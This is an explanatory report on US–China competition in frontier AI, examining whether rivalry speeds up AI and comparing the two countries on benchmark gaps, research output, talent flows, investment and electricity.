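# American technological leadership, competition from China and other Asian economies, and the pace of AI

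## What is the argument that competition with China threatens American leadership and speeds up AI?

The United States has for years had the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the world, and China is its closest competitor. American politicians, company leaders and researchers often join two claims about this rivalry. One is that China could take the technological lead away from the United States. The other is that the effort to keep or win that lead makes AI advance, and spread through the economy, faster than it otherwise would. The combined argument rests on four premises:

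1. Technological leadership gives a country economic and military power.
2. Foreign competitors can erode the American lead.
3. The threat of losing makes governments and companies on both sides move faster.
4. The changes that AI brings therefore come sooner.

In this argument, China is the only Asian country that rivals the United States in building the best models. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan matter mostly as suppliers of the chips, memory and materials that American AI companies depend on, although their firms also compete with American ones in parts of the chip industry.

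### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest in the world at the time. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word or part of a word. A program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly. This process repeats an enormous number of times. Developers then train the model further, on human ratings of its answers and on problems with checkable solutions, until it can follow instructions, write software or carry out a long task by itself.

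Developing an AI model takes data, researchers, chips and electricity. The data are mostly text, code and images. Researchers design the model, select the data and run many small experiments to find out which changes help. Specialised chips do the arithmetic, and "compute" is the usual word for the processing power they supply. Electricity runs and cools the data centres that house the chips. After training, every answer to a user also takes chips and electricity.

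People disagree about what limits AI progress most. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues that it is compute. More compute has produced most of the past gains in capability, and it also lets researchers run more of the experiments that lead to better methods. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it competes with Chinese laboratories and wants tighter limits on their access to chips, but its general point about scale is widely shared. The American government worries more about electricity. *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's strategy of July 2025, complains that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid.

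Some developers publish their models' parameters rather than keeping them secret and offering access only through a website or a paid connection. Anyone with suitable hardware can run, modify and keep such an open-weight model, whatever the developer later decides. The Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model this way. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), citing Fortune magazine, reported that this flexibility has led some American businesses to experiment with Chinese models, and that Chinese open models made up 41% of 2025 downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Users can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, which is one of Anthropic's objections to releasing models this way.

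Distillation means training one model to reproduce the answers that another, usually stronger, model gives to a large number of questions. Companies routinely do this with their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute with China is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models. The US government has complained of "industrial-scale distillation", according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

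Both practices make it harder to say which country is ahead. A country can win users by giving its models away even if they are weaker, and a developer short of chips can get part of the benefit of another developer's training run.

### Leading in what, and faster at what?

A country can lead in AI by making the discoveries, having the best product, being able to manufacture it, or using it widely. The United States has the best models, but Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks it 21st in the world in use, with 31.3% of working-age people having used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. The figure was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, 63.4% in Singapore, 37.1% in South Korea and 31.8% in Taiwan. These are estimates from Microsoft's own usage data, adjusted for things like internet access and the mix of devices in each country. They count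 a person who tried a chatbot once the same as one who works with it all day, so they don't measure well how deeply firms use AI. But such flaws can't easily explain so large a gap between the United States and the leading countries. The United States slipped from 23rd to 24th place in the second half of 2025, and Microsoft (2026) concluded from that period that leadership in innovation and infrastructure does not by itself bring wide use.

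Anthropic considers model capability the most important part of the competition, but it concedes that China could come out ahead with slightly weaker models if it adopted them faster at home and sold them cheaply abroad.

"Faster" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the frontier pace, which is how fast the best AI models become more capable, or the adoption pace, which is how fast firms, governments and households put AI to use. The two influence each other. The share of South Koreans using AI grew by 43% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and Microsoft attributes much of the growth across Asia to models that had become better at local languages. Adoption can also speed up the frontier, because paying users help finance the next training run. But a policy that speeds up one may do little for the other. For example, a government can order every ministry to use last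 year's models without making the best ones any better. The claim that rivalry accelerates AI is therefore unclear unless it specifies which pace is meant.

### What would count as evidence

The claim that leadership brings power has a mild and a strong form. The mild form, which is the official American view, is that the country with the best AI grows richer, sets technical standards and has better weapons. The Action Plan's opening lines, which the Washington think tank CNAS reprinted in *Noteworthy* (2025), say that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will gain "broad economic and military benefits."

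Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the strong form of this argument the dominance doctrine. Its believers expect AI systems to eventually do most of the work of AI research. The country with the better systems would then also improve them faster, so even a small lead would keep growing. That country would use AI to develop new weapons and defences, including cyberattacks that could disable an opponent's ability to retaliate. It could then neutralise any opponent at little expense or risk, which believers call a decisive strategic advantage.

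The mild form of the argument would gain support if the country with the best models gained growth, exports or military capability that countries with slightly worse models could not match. A small example comes from April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected partners access to a model named Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A government with sole access to such a model could instead have used it to break into other countries' systems. Being first was therefore an advantage in this case, at least for as long as nobody else had an equal model.

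The strong form of the argument is weakest on how long a lead would last. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely even if American ones reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, just as the United States failed to keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why model capability should matter more than manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. The dominance doctrine remains a forecast, because no country has yet built the kind of system it describes.

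Whether competitors can erode the American lead is easier to check, because both sides keep releasing models. It would take a gap that narrowed over several releases, not one impressive model, to support the premise. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world shortly after its release in July 2026 and ninth by the middle of September, ABC News reported. Anthropic attributes the small gap to Chinese talent combined with distillation, smuggled chips and the use of data centres outside China. If that is right, Chinese models should fall further behind once the United States cuts off the last three. If they stayed close, the threat to the lead would be more serious than Anthropic thinks.

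The claim that this threat speeds up AI is harder to establish. According to Anthropic, close competition from Chinese models could push companies to release products before testing them properly and make governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Good evidence would be decisions that companies or governments would not have made without competition from China, such as increasing a budget, dropping a rule or shortening a test. Speeches are poor evidence because a company that wants public money or lighter regulation has good reason to mention China whatever its motives. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article critical of the industry, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in government funding to keep up. One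 official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The argument also assumes that both countries are rushing to develop AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the rush may so far be mostly American, at least at the frontier.

Even if everyone hurried, AI-driven change would not necessarily come sooner. Rivalry also involves holding the other side back, as the United States does by limiting China's supply of chips, so the effect on the world depends on the balance between the two. Progress may also speed up for unrelated reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. He attributes this mainly to recursive self-improvement,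 in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. That acceleration could have happened with only one AI power, although rivalry might make companies less willing to restrain it. Delays also occur outside the laboratory, and Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy.

The claim that competition with China threatens American power and the claim that it speeds up AI rest on different assumptions. The United States can lose power to China only if technological leadership confers power and the American lead can erode. Competition can speed up AI even if neither is true, as long as people in charge believe both. They may change budgets and repeal rules in response to an exaggerated threat just as they would for a real one, so someone can reject the alarm about China and still expect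 it to accelerate AI.

### From China's 2017 plan to DeepSeek

The AI version of this argument goes back to July 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI. According to DigiChina's English text, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and noted that developed countries were already making it a national strategy. Chinese officials thus saw themselves as joining a contest from behind. By their own account, China led in speech and image recognition and came second in papers and patents, but lacked major original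 results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, as Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*. The plan nevertheless caused alarm in the United States, which Transformer traces through the following years. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2021 a national commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. After OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, some officials began to think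 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They feared that the first country to reach it would keep its advantage permanently.

By late 2024 this idea had reached official reports. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) recounts that a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It was still a minority view. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (January 2025), most American politicians wanted to preserve a general technological advantage over China, and the idea of a race to superintelligence had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy.

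On 20 January 2025 Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost less than comparable American ones and soon upset stock markets around the world. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, used R1's strength to argue for fewer rules in America. He said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to remove an order which "hamstrung American AI companies".

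### The main positions

The Trump administration wants to race to stay ahead, and in its Action Plan it calls for the United States to have the most powerful AI systems and lead the world in applying them. Amodei wants developers to slow the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up, but, as Kumari reports, he thinks American companies should not slow by more than their lead over China allows. Others reject the idea that the two countries are in a race that one of them will win. The Cambridge researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that China's strategy puts long-term development first. Transformer's writer, a co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's, adds that the race narrative could become self-fulfilling if enough people in both capitals act on it.

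## How far ahead are American AI models?

The best American models are more capable than the best Chinese ones on almost every broad measure, but estimates of their lead in 2026 ranged from almost nothing to about 8 months. Stanford University's annual AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March and described it as effectively closed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April, was about 8 months behind the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that collects test results, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from an earlier gap of 6 to 10 months.

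The British estimate covers open-weight models from any country. But nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so comparing open with closed models usually gives much the same result as comparing China with the United States. The estimates disagree mostly because they use different tests and convert the results into a gap in different ways.

### Votes and percentages

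The Stanford figure comes from Arena, a website where people type in a request, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. A 400-point difference means the higher-rated model should win ten votes for every one it loses. In March the leading American model was 39 points ahead of the leading Chinese one, and by that formula users would choose the American answer about 56% of the time.

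The 2.7% gap is 39 points divided by a rating of roughly 1,450, and it means little because such ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. Votes also depend on what ordinary users notice. Several models can answer most everyday questions well, so tone and layout may decide the vote, and the ability to solve much harder problems earns a model few extra votes. The Arena result is good evidence that Chinese models are nearly as useful as American ones in everyday conversation, but poor evidence of how they compare in research mathematics or hacking.

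Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, also measures the gap as a percentage. Its *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) found that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% by October. Differences in test scores can also mislead. Two models that score 97% and 94% on an easy test are about 3% apart, although the weaker one makes twice as many mistakes. Bloomberg's series is more useful for showing how the gap is changing than for its exact size, and it suggests that Chinese models gained ground in the first half of 2026.

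### How CAISI compares models

CAISI and Epoch try to get around this problem by estimating the underlying ability that would produce a model's scores. Both borrow from item response theory, a statistical method for comparing students and exam questions. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task in a test as a question. A model has a capability θ, a task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

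p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), the model has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then scales the scores so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. Where V4 Pro has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The older American model closest in score to V4 Pro was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about 8 months earlier.

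On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, however, V4 Pro did about as well as two American models that were only 2 months old. The measured gap depends largely on whether a test is still hard and whether its questions are secret. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a public set of problems from a school mathematics competition, which is too easy to separate them. V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench, an unpublished test written by CAISI that requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. On the unpublished part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46% and 79%.

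Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can also train a model on similar tasks in ways that raise its score more than its general skill. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private tests, and it suspects that open-weight developers work harder to raise public scores.

Outsiders cannot check private tests, and CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the outcome. As precautions, the agency committed to a list of tests in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on a public science test to make sure it was running the model properly. The weights it gave the tests are harder to defend as neutral. Cybersecurity counts for a fifth of the total, and V4 Pro solved only about 32% of CAISI's hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. Someone who cared mainly about mathematics would weight the tests differently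 and find a smaller gap.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a shorter lag for another Chinese model. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, performed as well overall as an American model from December 2025, and as well in cybersecurity as one from February 2026. The lag had apparently fallen from 8 months to 6, but CAISI had left out the abstract puzzles this time, so the new mix of tests could account for part of the change. CAISI also switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models when it measured their capabilities, because testers can't tell whether a model could attack a program if it refuses to try. The scores therefore reflect more than an ordinary customer can get from the models.

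### How scores become months

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale, on which GPT-5 has 150 points and GPT-5.5 about 158. The anonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Epoch estimates, for each test, how capable a model must be to score 50% and how steeply scores rise with capability. A model doesn't have to take every test to be placed on the scale. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that some people in the field regard the index as the most reliable single measure of AI progress.

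Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models scored on average 8 points below the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, the best score takes about 7 months to rise 8 points, but Epoch AI reports a lag of only 4 months for the same period.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch handles uncertainty. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. To judge this, it recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results. If the open-weight model scores higher than the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up. This rule is generous to open-weight models, and when Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central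 estimate to be higher, the lag grew to 6 months.

What remains is partly rounding and partly an effect of using a trend line, which treats progress as smooth although the frontier actually jumps whenever a company releases a better model. On 1 March 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, with 148.2 points. The best closed model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 156.6. The conversion from this one gap could go three ways:

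- The 8.4 points between them correspond to about 7.2 months on the trend line.
- The first closed model with a higher score than Kimi K2.5 was GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025. Counting from that date gives a little under 7 months.
- GPT-5 was less than 2 points ahead, well within the margin of error. If the first clearly better model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro of 18 November, which was about 5 points ahead, the lag was only three and a half months.

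Epoch's estimate of 4 months is therefore close to the shortest plausible lag given the data. It is not directly comparable with the 7-month average for China, so the two figures do not show that the gap has almost halved. This is because Epoch used a different rule for the Chinese comparison, counting two models as equal only if they were within 1 point of each other. The lag in that comparison ranged from 4 to 14 months, peaking in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The data end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

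All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Estimating how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level requires a forecast, and that time could be considerably longer if the follower improves more slowly than the leader did.

### Kimi K3 as a test case

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Moonshot published results from 35 tests, and K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of the tests concerned vision or tasks in which the model works as an agent. None covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and none seriously tested mathematics.

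Results for Kimi K3 from outside Moonshot, its developer, were much more uneven. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that the model ranked first in web design but performed weakly in advanced mathematics. *Kimi K3* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reported that it did well in office work. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported the results of a joint British and American hacking test.

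| Test | What the model does | Kimi K3 | American model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Arena: Frontend | Builds web pages, which users compare | 1,679 | 1,631 (Claude Fable 5) | The Decoder |
| AA-Briefcase | Produces spreadsheets and other office work from thousands of files | 1,543 | 1,574 (Claude Fable 5) | Artificial Analysis |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many tests combined | 157.3 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | Epoch AI |
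| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves expert-level mathematics problems | about 39% | close to 90% | The Decoder |
| ExploitBench | Turns known software flaws into working attacks | 32.2% | 76.2% | UK AISI and CAISI |

K3 was the first Chinese model to take first place in that web design ranking. It led by 48 points, which by the usual formula means that users would prefer its page about 57% of the time. The Decoder called the margin wide, but it is only slightly larger than the American lead on Arena in March, which Stanford took as a sign that the gap had closed.

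ExploitBench is more demanding. It uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of 16 steps it completes, from crashing the program to running its own code. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had scored at 21.4% earlier in July, but completed less than half as many steps as the American model.

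K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work whose tasks are entirely private, which is some evidence against the idea that Chinese models only look good on public tests. Moonshot may have trained K3 for office work, which would help it with unseen office tasks but not with mathematics. K3 was also slow, taking nearly an hour per task, and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

The estimated lag in months depends on the index. Using Epoch's scale, the analyst scaling01 estimated that K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. The estimate used a preliminary score, but the score Epoch later published falls between the same two American models, from February and March 2026, so the range still holds. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, the lag was only 1.2 to 1.6 months. The analyst objected that this index's makers chose the weights by hand, gave 58% to agent tasks and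 short programming problems, and ignored how hard each test was. The index might be better described as a measure of everyday usefulness. Agentic programming is also where Chinese developers seem to have gained most from following American models, including through distillation.

### Standings at the end of 2026

In October Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranks it fourth, with 55 points on version 4.3.2 of the index. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The change of version widened the gap between open-weight and closed models from 3 points to 12, without any new model.

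Private tests or tests with secret answers now made up 60% of the index. Artificial Analysis had also dropped three older tests and added harder ones, including a private test of whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's code. Science now counted for a quarter of the total, as much as programming. Because these changes came at the same time, nobody can tell how much of the extra gap comes from secrecy and how much from difficulty or subject. The wider gap does suggest that the old version overstated Chinese models' ability on hard, unfamiliar work. Scores from different versions are not comparable. K3.1 Pro scored 55, for example, while its predecessor had scored 57 on an earlier version in July.

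The gap then widened further, this time because of a better American model. By late November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Fable 5.2 the top score of 65 points and K3.1 Pro, still the best Chinese model, 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (4 December 2026) puts the gap at only 11 to 12 points, a figure that matches the October standings and probably leaves out Fable 5.2.

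EconoTimes also reports that K3.1 Pro reached the level of an unnamed American closed model within 93 days, according to Artificial Analysis' new Progress Index, which tracks capability over time. K3.1 Pro could still be more than three months behind the best American model, so this short lag is compatible with its trailing by 18 points.

The latest comparison in months on Epoch's scale, from a report cited by Tom's Hardware, put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 came out after that comparison, so the lag may have grown since. Tom's Hardware also mentions a projection that the lag could reach nine months if limits on distillation and access to chips hold back Chinese developers. The best Chinese models thus went from four or five months behind in July to six or seven in the autumn, which is about the average since 2023. In July, scaling01 had extended the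 trends on the Artificial Analysis index and projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones on it in late 2027, but the autumn standings moved in the opposite direction.

By mid-August Epoch AI had also recorded scores of 156.4 for a model from Alibaba and 155.2 for one from DeepSeek, both within about 2 points of K3. China therefore has several developers at a similar level, and the failure of any one of them would not change the gap with American models much. However, the data do not show that gap narrowing steadily from one release to the next.

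Price also affects how much such a gap matters to customers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.3 scored 60 points at $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. A company with routine work might well choose the cheaper model.

### Models that companies have not released

All of these comparisons start from the date a company releases a model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models to themselves for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It adds two months to Epoch's average of seven. The two months are a personal estimate, and the article is not independent support for the seven, which it takes from Epoch.

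Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that helped Firefox's developers find security bugs, shows how much comparing public releases can understate a lead. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to it from 24 February 2026, though perhaps not in its final form. Selected partners got it in April, and the public got Claude Fable 5, a model of similar strength, on 9 June. If a Chinese company had released an equally good model that day, Epoch's index would have shown no gap, even though Anthropic had been using such a model for three and a half months.

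The analyst also forecast when Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview, which was announced in April. The central forecasts for Moonshot and Z.ai were both late December 2026, or about 8.6 and 8.8 months after the announcement. The Z.ai forecast had a margin of several months. These lags are much longer than K3's lag of roughly 5 months on the backward-looking measure. However, the comparison uses an estimated score for Mythos Preview because Epoch had not published one.

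Chinese developers sometimes hold models back too. Z.ai delayed publishing the parameters of GLM-5.3 because people might use it for hacking, and Moonshot had not yet published the parameters of K3.1 Pro when the model topped the open-weight ranking in October. If this became normal, release dates would understate Chinese progress as well, and the two-month correction would be too large. Epoch AI expects that unreleased models make its estimate of the gap too small, but it has not estimated by how much.

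### What a month of lead is worth

The best score on Epoch's index rose by about 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then it has risen by 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 and finds that the pace nearly doubled. A 7-month lead amounted to about 3.5 points at the old pace and amounts to about 8 at the new one.

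Researchers often describe a model's ability in software work by how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. scaling01 writes that this length now doubles about every 4 months. At that rate, a developer with a 7-month lead has a model that can handle tasks more than three times as long as its competitor's can.

Faster progress also distorts comparisons over time. A 5-point gap represented 10 months of progress at the old pace but represents little more than 4 at the new one, so Chinese models could appear to be catching up in months without closing any of the gap in capability. Epoch's figures up to June 2026 fit a straight line and show no further acceleration. If AI has advanced much faster since the summer, as Amodei believes, Chinese developers will have to speed up by the same amount just to stay six or seven months behind, and even then the gap in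 capability will grow.

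## Who leads in research, talent, investment, electricity and manufacturing?

China produces more AI papers and patents than the United States and installs far more factory robots. American AI companies attract far more private investment and release more notable models. The figures below come from Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, which also describes the gap between the best American and Chinese models as effectively closed.

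| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% of world total | 7.3% |
| Citations of AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% of world total | 12.6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% of world total | 12.1% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 295,000 | 34,200 |

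### Papers, patents and models

China's lead in research shrinks as the measure becomes more selective. In 2024, China published 2.4 times as many AI papers as the United States and received 1.6 times as many citations, but American institutions contributed to slightly more of the 100 most-cited papers. That American lead has narrowed since 2021, when the United States had 64 of the top 100 and China had 33. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both.

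The paper counts cover only publications in English, and Stanford HAI could not identify the country of 39% of the papers from 2024. It suspects that this share jumped because the underlying database changed. The American share of papers fell by 3 percentage points the same year, which may be partly because more American papers had no identified country.

Paper counts also leave out what companies keep secret. Companies produced more than 90% of the notable models of 2025 but contributed to only 6 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, down from 19 in 2022. Developers released 80 of 95 notable models without the code used to train them. The research figures therefore probably omit much of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have learned about building frontier models, which would make the United States look weaker than it is.

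China's lead in patents is larger but means less. Stanford HAI credits each patent to the country whose patent office first granted it, so an American company's invention counts as Chinese if the company patented it in China first. Standards also differ between offices. American patents received 52% of all citations to AI patents between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 30%. About 44% of Chinese AI patents have never been cited, compared with 19% of American ones. Citations are a disputed measure of a patent's importance, and inventors tend to cite people from their own country, but a gap this large suggests that many Chinese patents have had little influence.

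Epoch AI compiles the list of notable models, selecting those that advance the state of the art, are historically significant or attract many citations. OpenAI accounted for 19 entries and Alibaba for 11, so a company that releases many versions can substantially raise its country's total. The count shows that the United States and China both have a broad industry, but it weights small and frontier models equally.

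A country can also use ideas that it did not produce, which makes research ties abroad valuable. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) covers almost 2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. It compares the number of joint papers between each pair of countries with the number expected by chance, given how much each country collaborates overall. Between 2017 and 2021, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with 17. The two countries worked together and cited each other less than chance would predict. Both shortfalls had grown since 2000, even though the number of joint papers rose.

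The wider network gives the United States an advantage, but one it could lose. India, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan moved closer to China and further from the United States over the period, while Britain and Germany moved the opposite way. The collaboration data end before the American chip restrictions of October 2022, so they cannot show how the restrictions affected research.

### Are AI researchers leaving America?

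The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year, according to Stanford HAI. Yet *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) found very little sign of an exodus. It followed 100 researchers with first degrees from China who were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 had gone elsewhere.

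Both findings can be true because the 89% fall concerns new arrivals, while the 100 researchers were already in the country. Losing 13 of 100 people in six years is a little over 2% a year. At that rate, a country will have a large pool of researchers long after newcomers stop arriving. Stanford HAI counts about 220,000 AI authors and inventors in the United States, more than four times as many as in India, the next country in its data. Fewer arrivals therefore do harm slowly, as people retire or leave and nobody replaces them.

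The 89% figure is less reliable than it looks. It comes from Zeki, a data company that reconstructs careers from public online information. People often update their profiles late, and Zeki assumes they have not moved until new information appears. Some of the steep fall in the last year may therefore disappear as people update their profiles. More people still arrived than left in 2025, but the net inflow averaged only 26 a month, down from a peak of about 325 in 2022. Zeki's data also exclude people working in China, so they cannot show whether China gained the researchers that America failed to attract.

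Sheehan and Zhuang's sample has the opposite weakness. It includes only people who had published at NeurIPS, a selective AI conference, by 2019, so it leaves out younger people who have since had to decide whether to move to the United States at all. Other data from the same conference suggest that more of them are staying in China. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of sampled authors working at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%. The 2022 study reports that more Chinese researchers were choosing to stay at home, but does not give the exact proportion.

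Averages can also hide the importance of a few people. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who returned to China, founded Moonshot AI in 2023. His company made the best Chinese model available at the end of 2026.

Qian argues that Americans worry too much about Chinese talent. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, and Chinese laboratories find it hard to lure them back because they pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips to test new ideas. Qian also points out that DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. But this comparison could equally support the opposite conclusion, because if such a small company can stay within months of the frontier, China may not need to win back many researchers to remain a close competitor.

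### How much does China's state money change the picture?

Private investment in AI companies in 2025 was 23 times as large in the United States as in China. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round that March was more than three times China's total for the year. These figures exclude Chinese government guidance funds, which invest public money in companies that serve the state's priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. In March 2025 China also announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies.

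Counting China's state guidance funds narrows its AI investment gap with the United States but does not close it. Private investors put $757 billion into American AI companies between 2013 and 2025 and $132 billion into Chinese ones. Including the guidance funds would raise China's total to about $316 billion, or roughly 40% of the American figure. This comparison is rough because the periods do not match exactly. It also leaves out American public spending, but that was only about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024.

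The investment figures count only money that companies raise from investors, so they exclude what Google, Alibaba and other established companies spend from their own revenue. They are also not adjusted for lower Chinese salaries, which mean that a dollar pays for far more research staff in China than in America. Advanced chips, the largest expense for frontier developers, are no cheaper in China. America therefore does lead in funding, but probably by less than 23 to 1.

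### When electricity matters and when chips do

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and some people expect this to decide the contest. Whether it could do so depends on which input runs out first. The compute that a country can actually use is roughly

C = min(N × c, P × e)

Here N is the number of chips, c is the computing speed of each chip, P is the electric power available to data centres, and e is the computing speed that each watt supports. Usable compute is the smaller of Nc and Pe, so adding chips or power doesn't increase it when the other is scarce.

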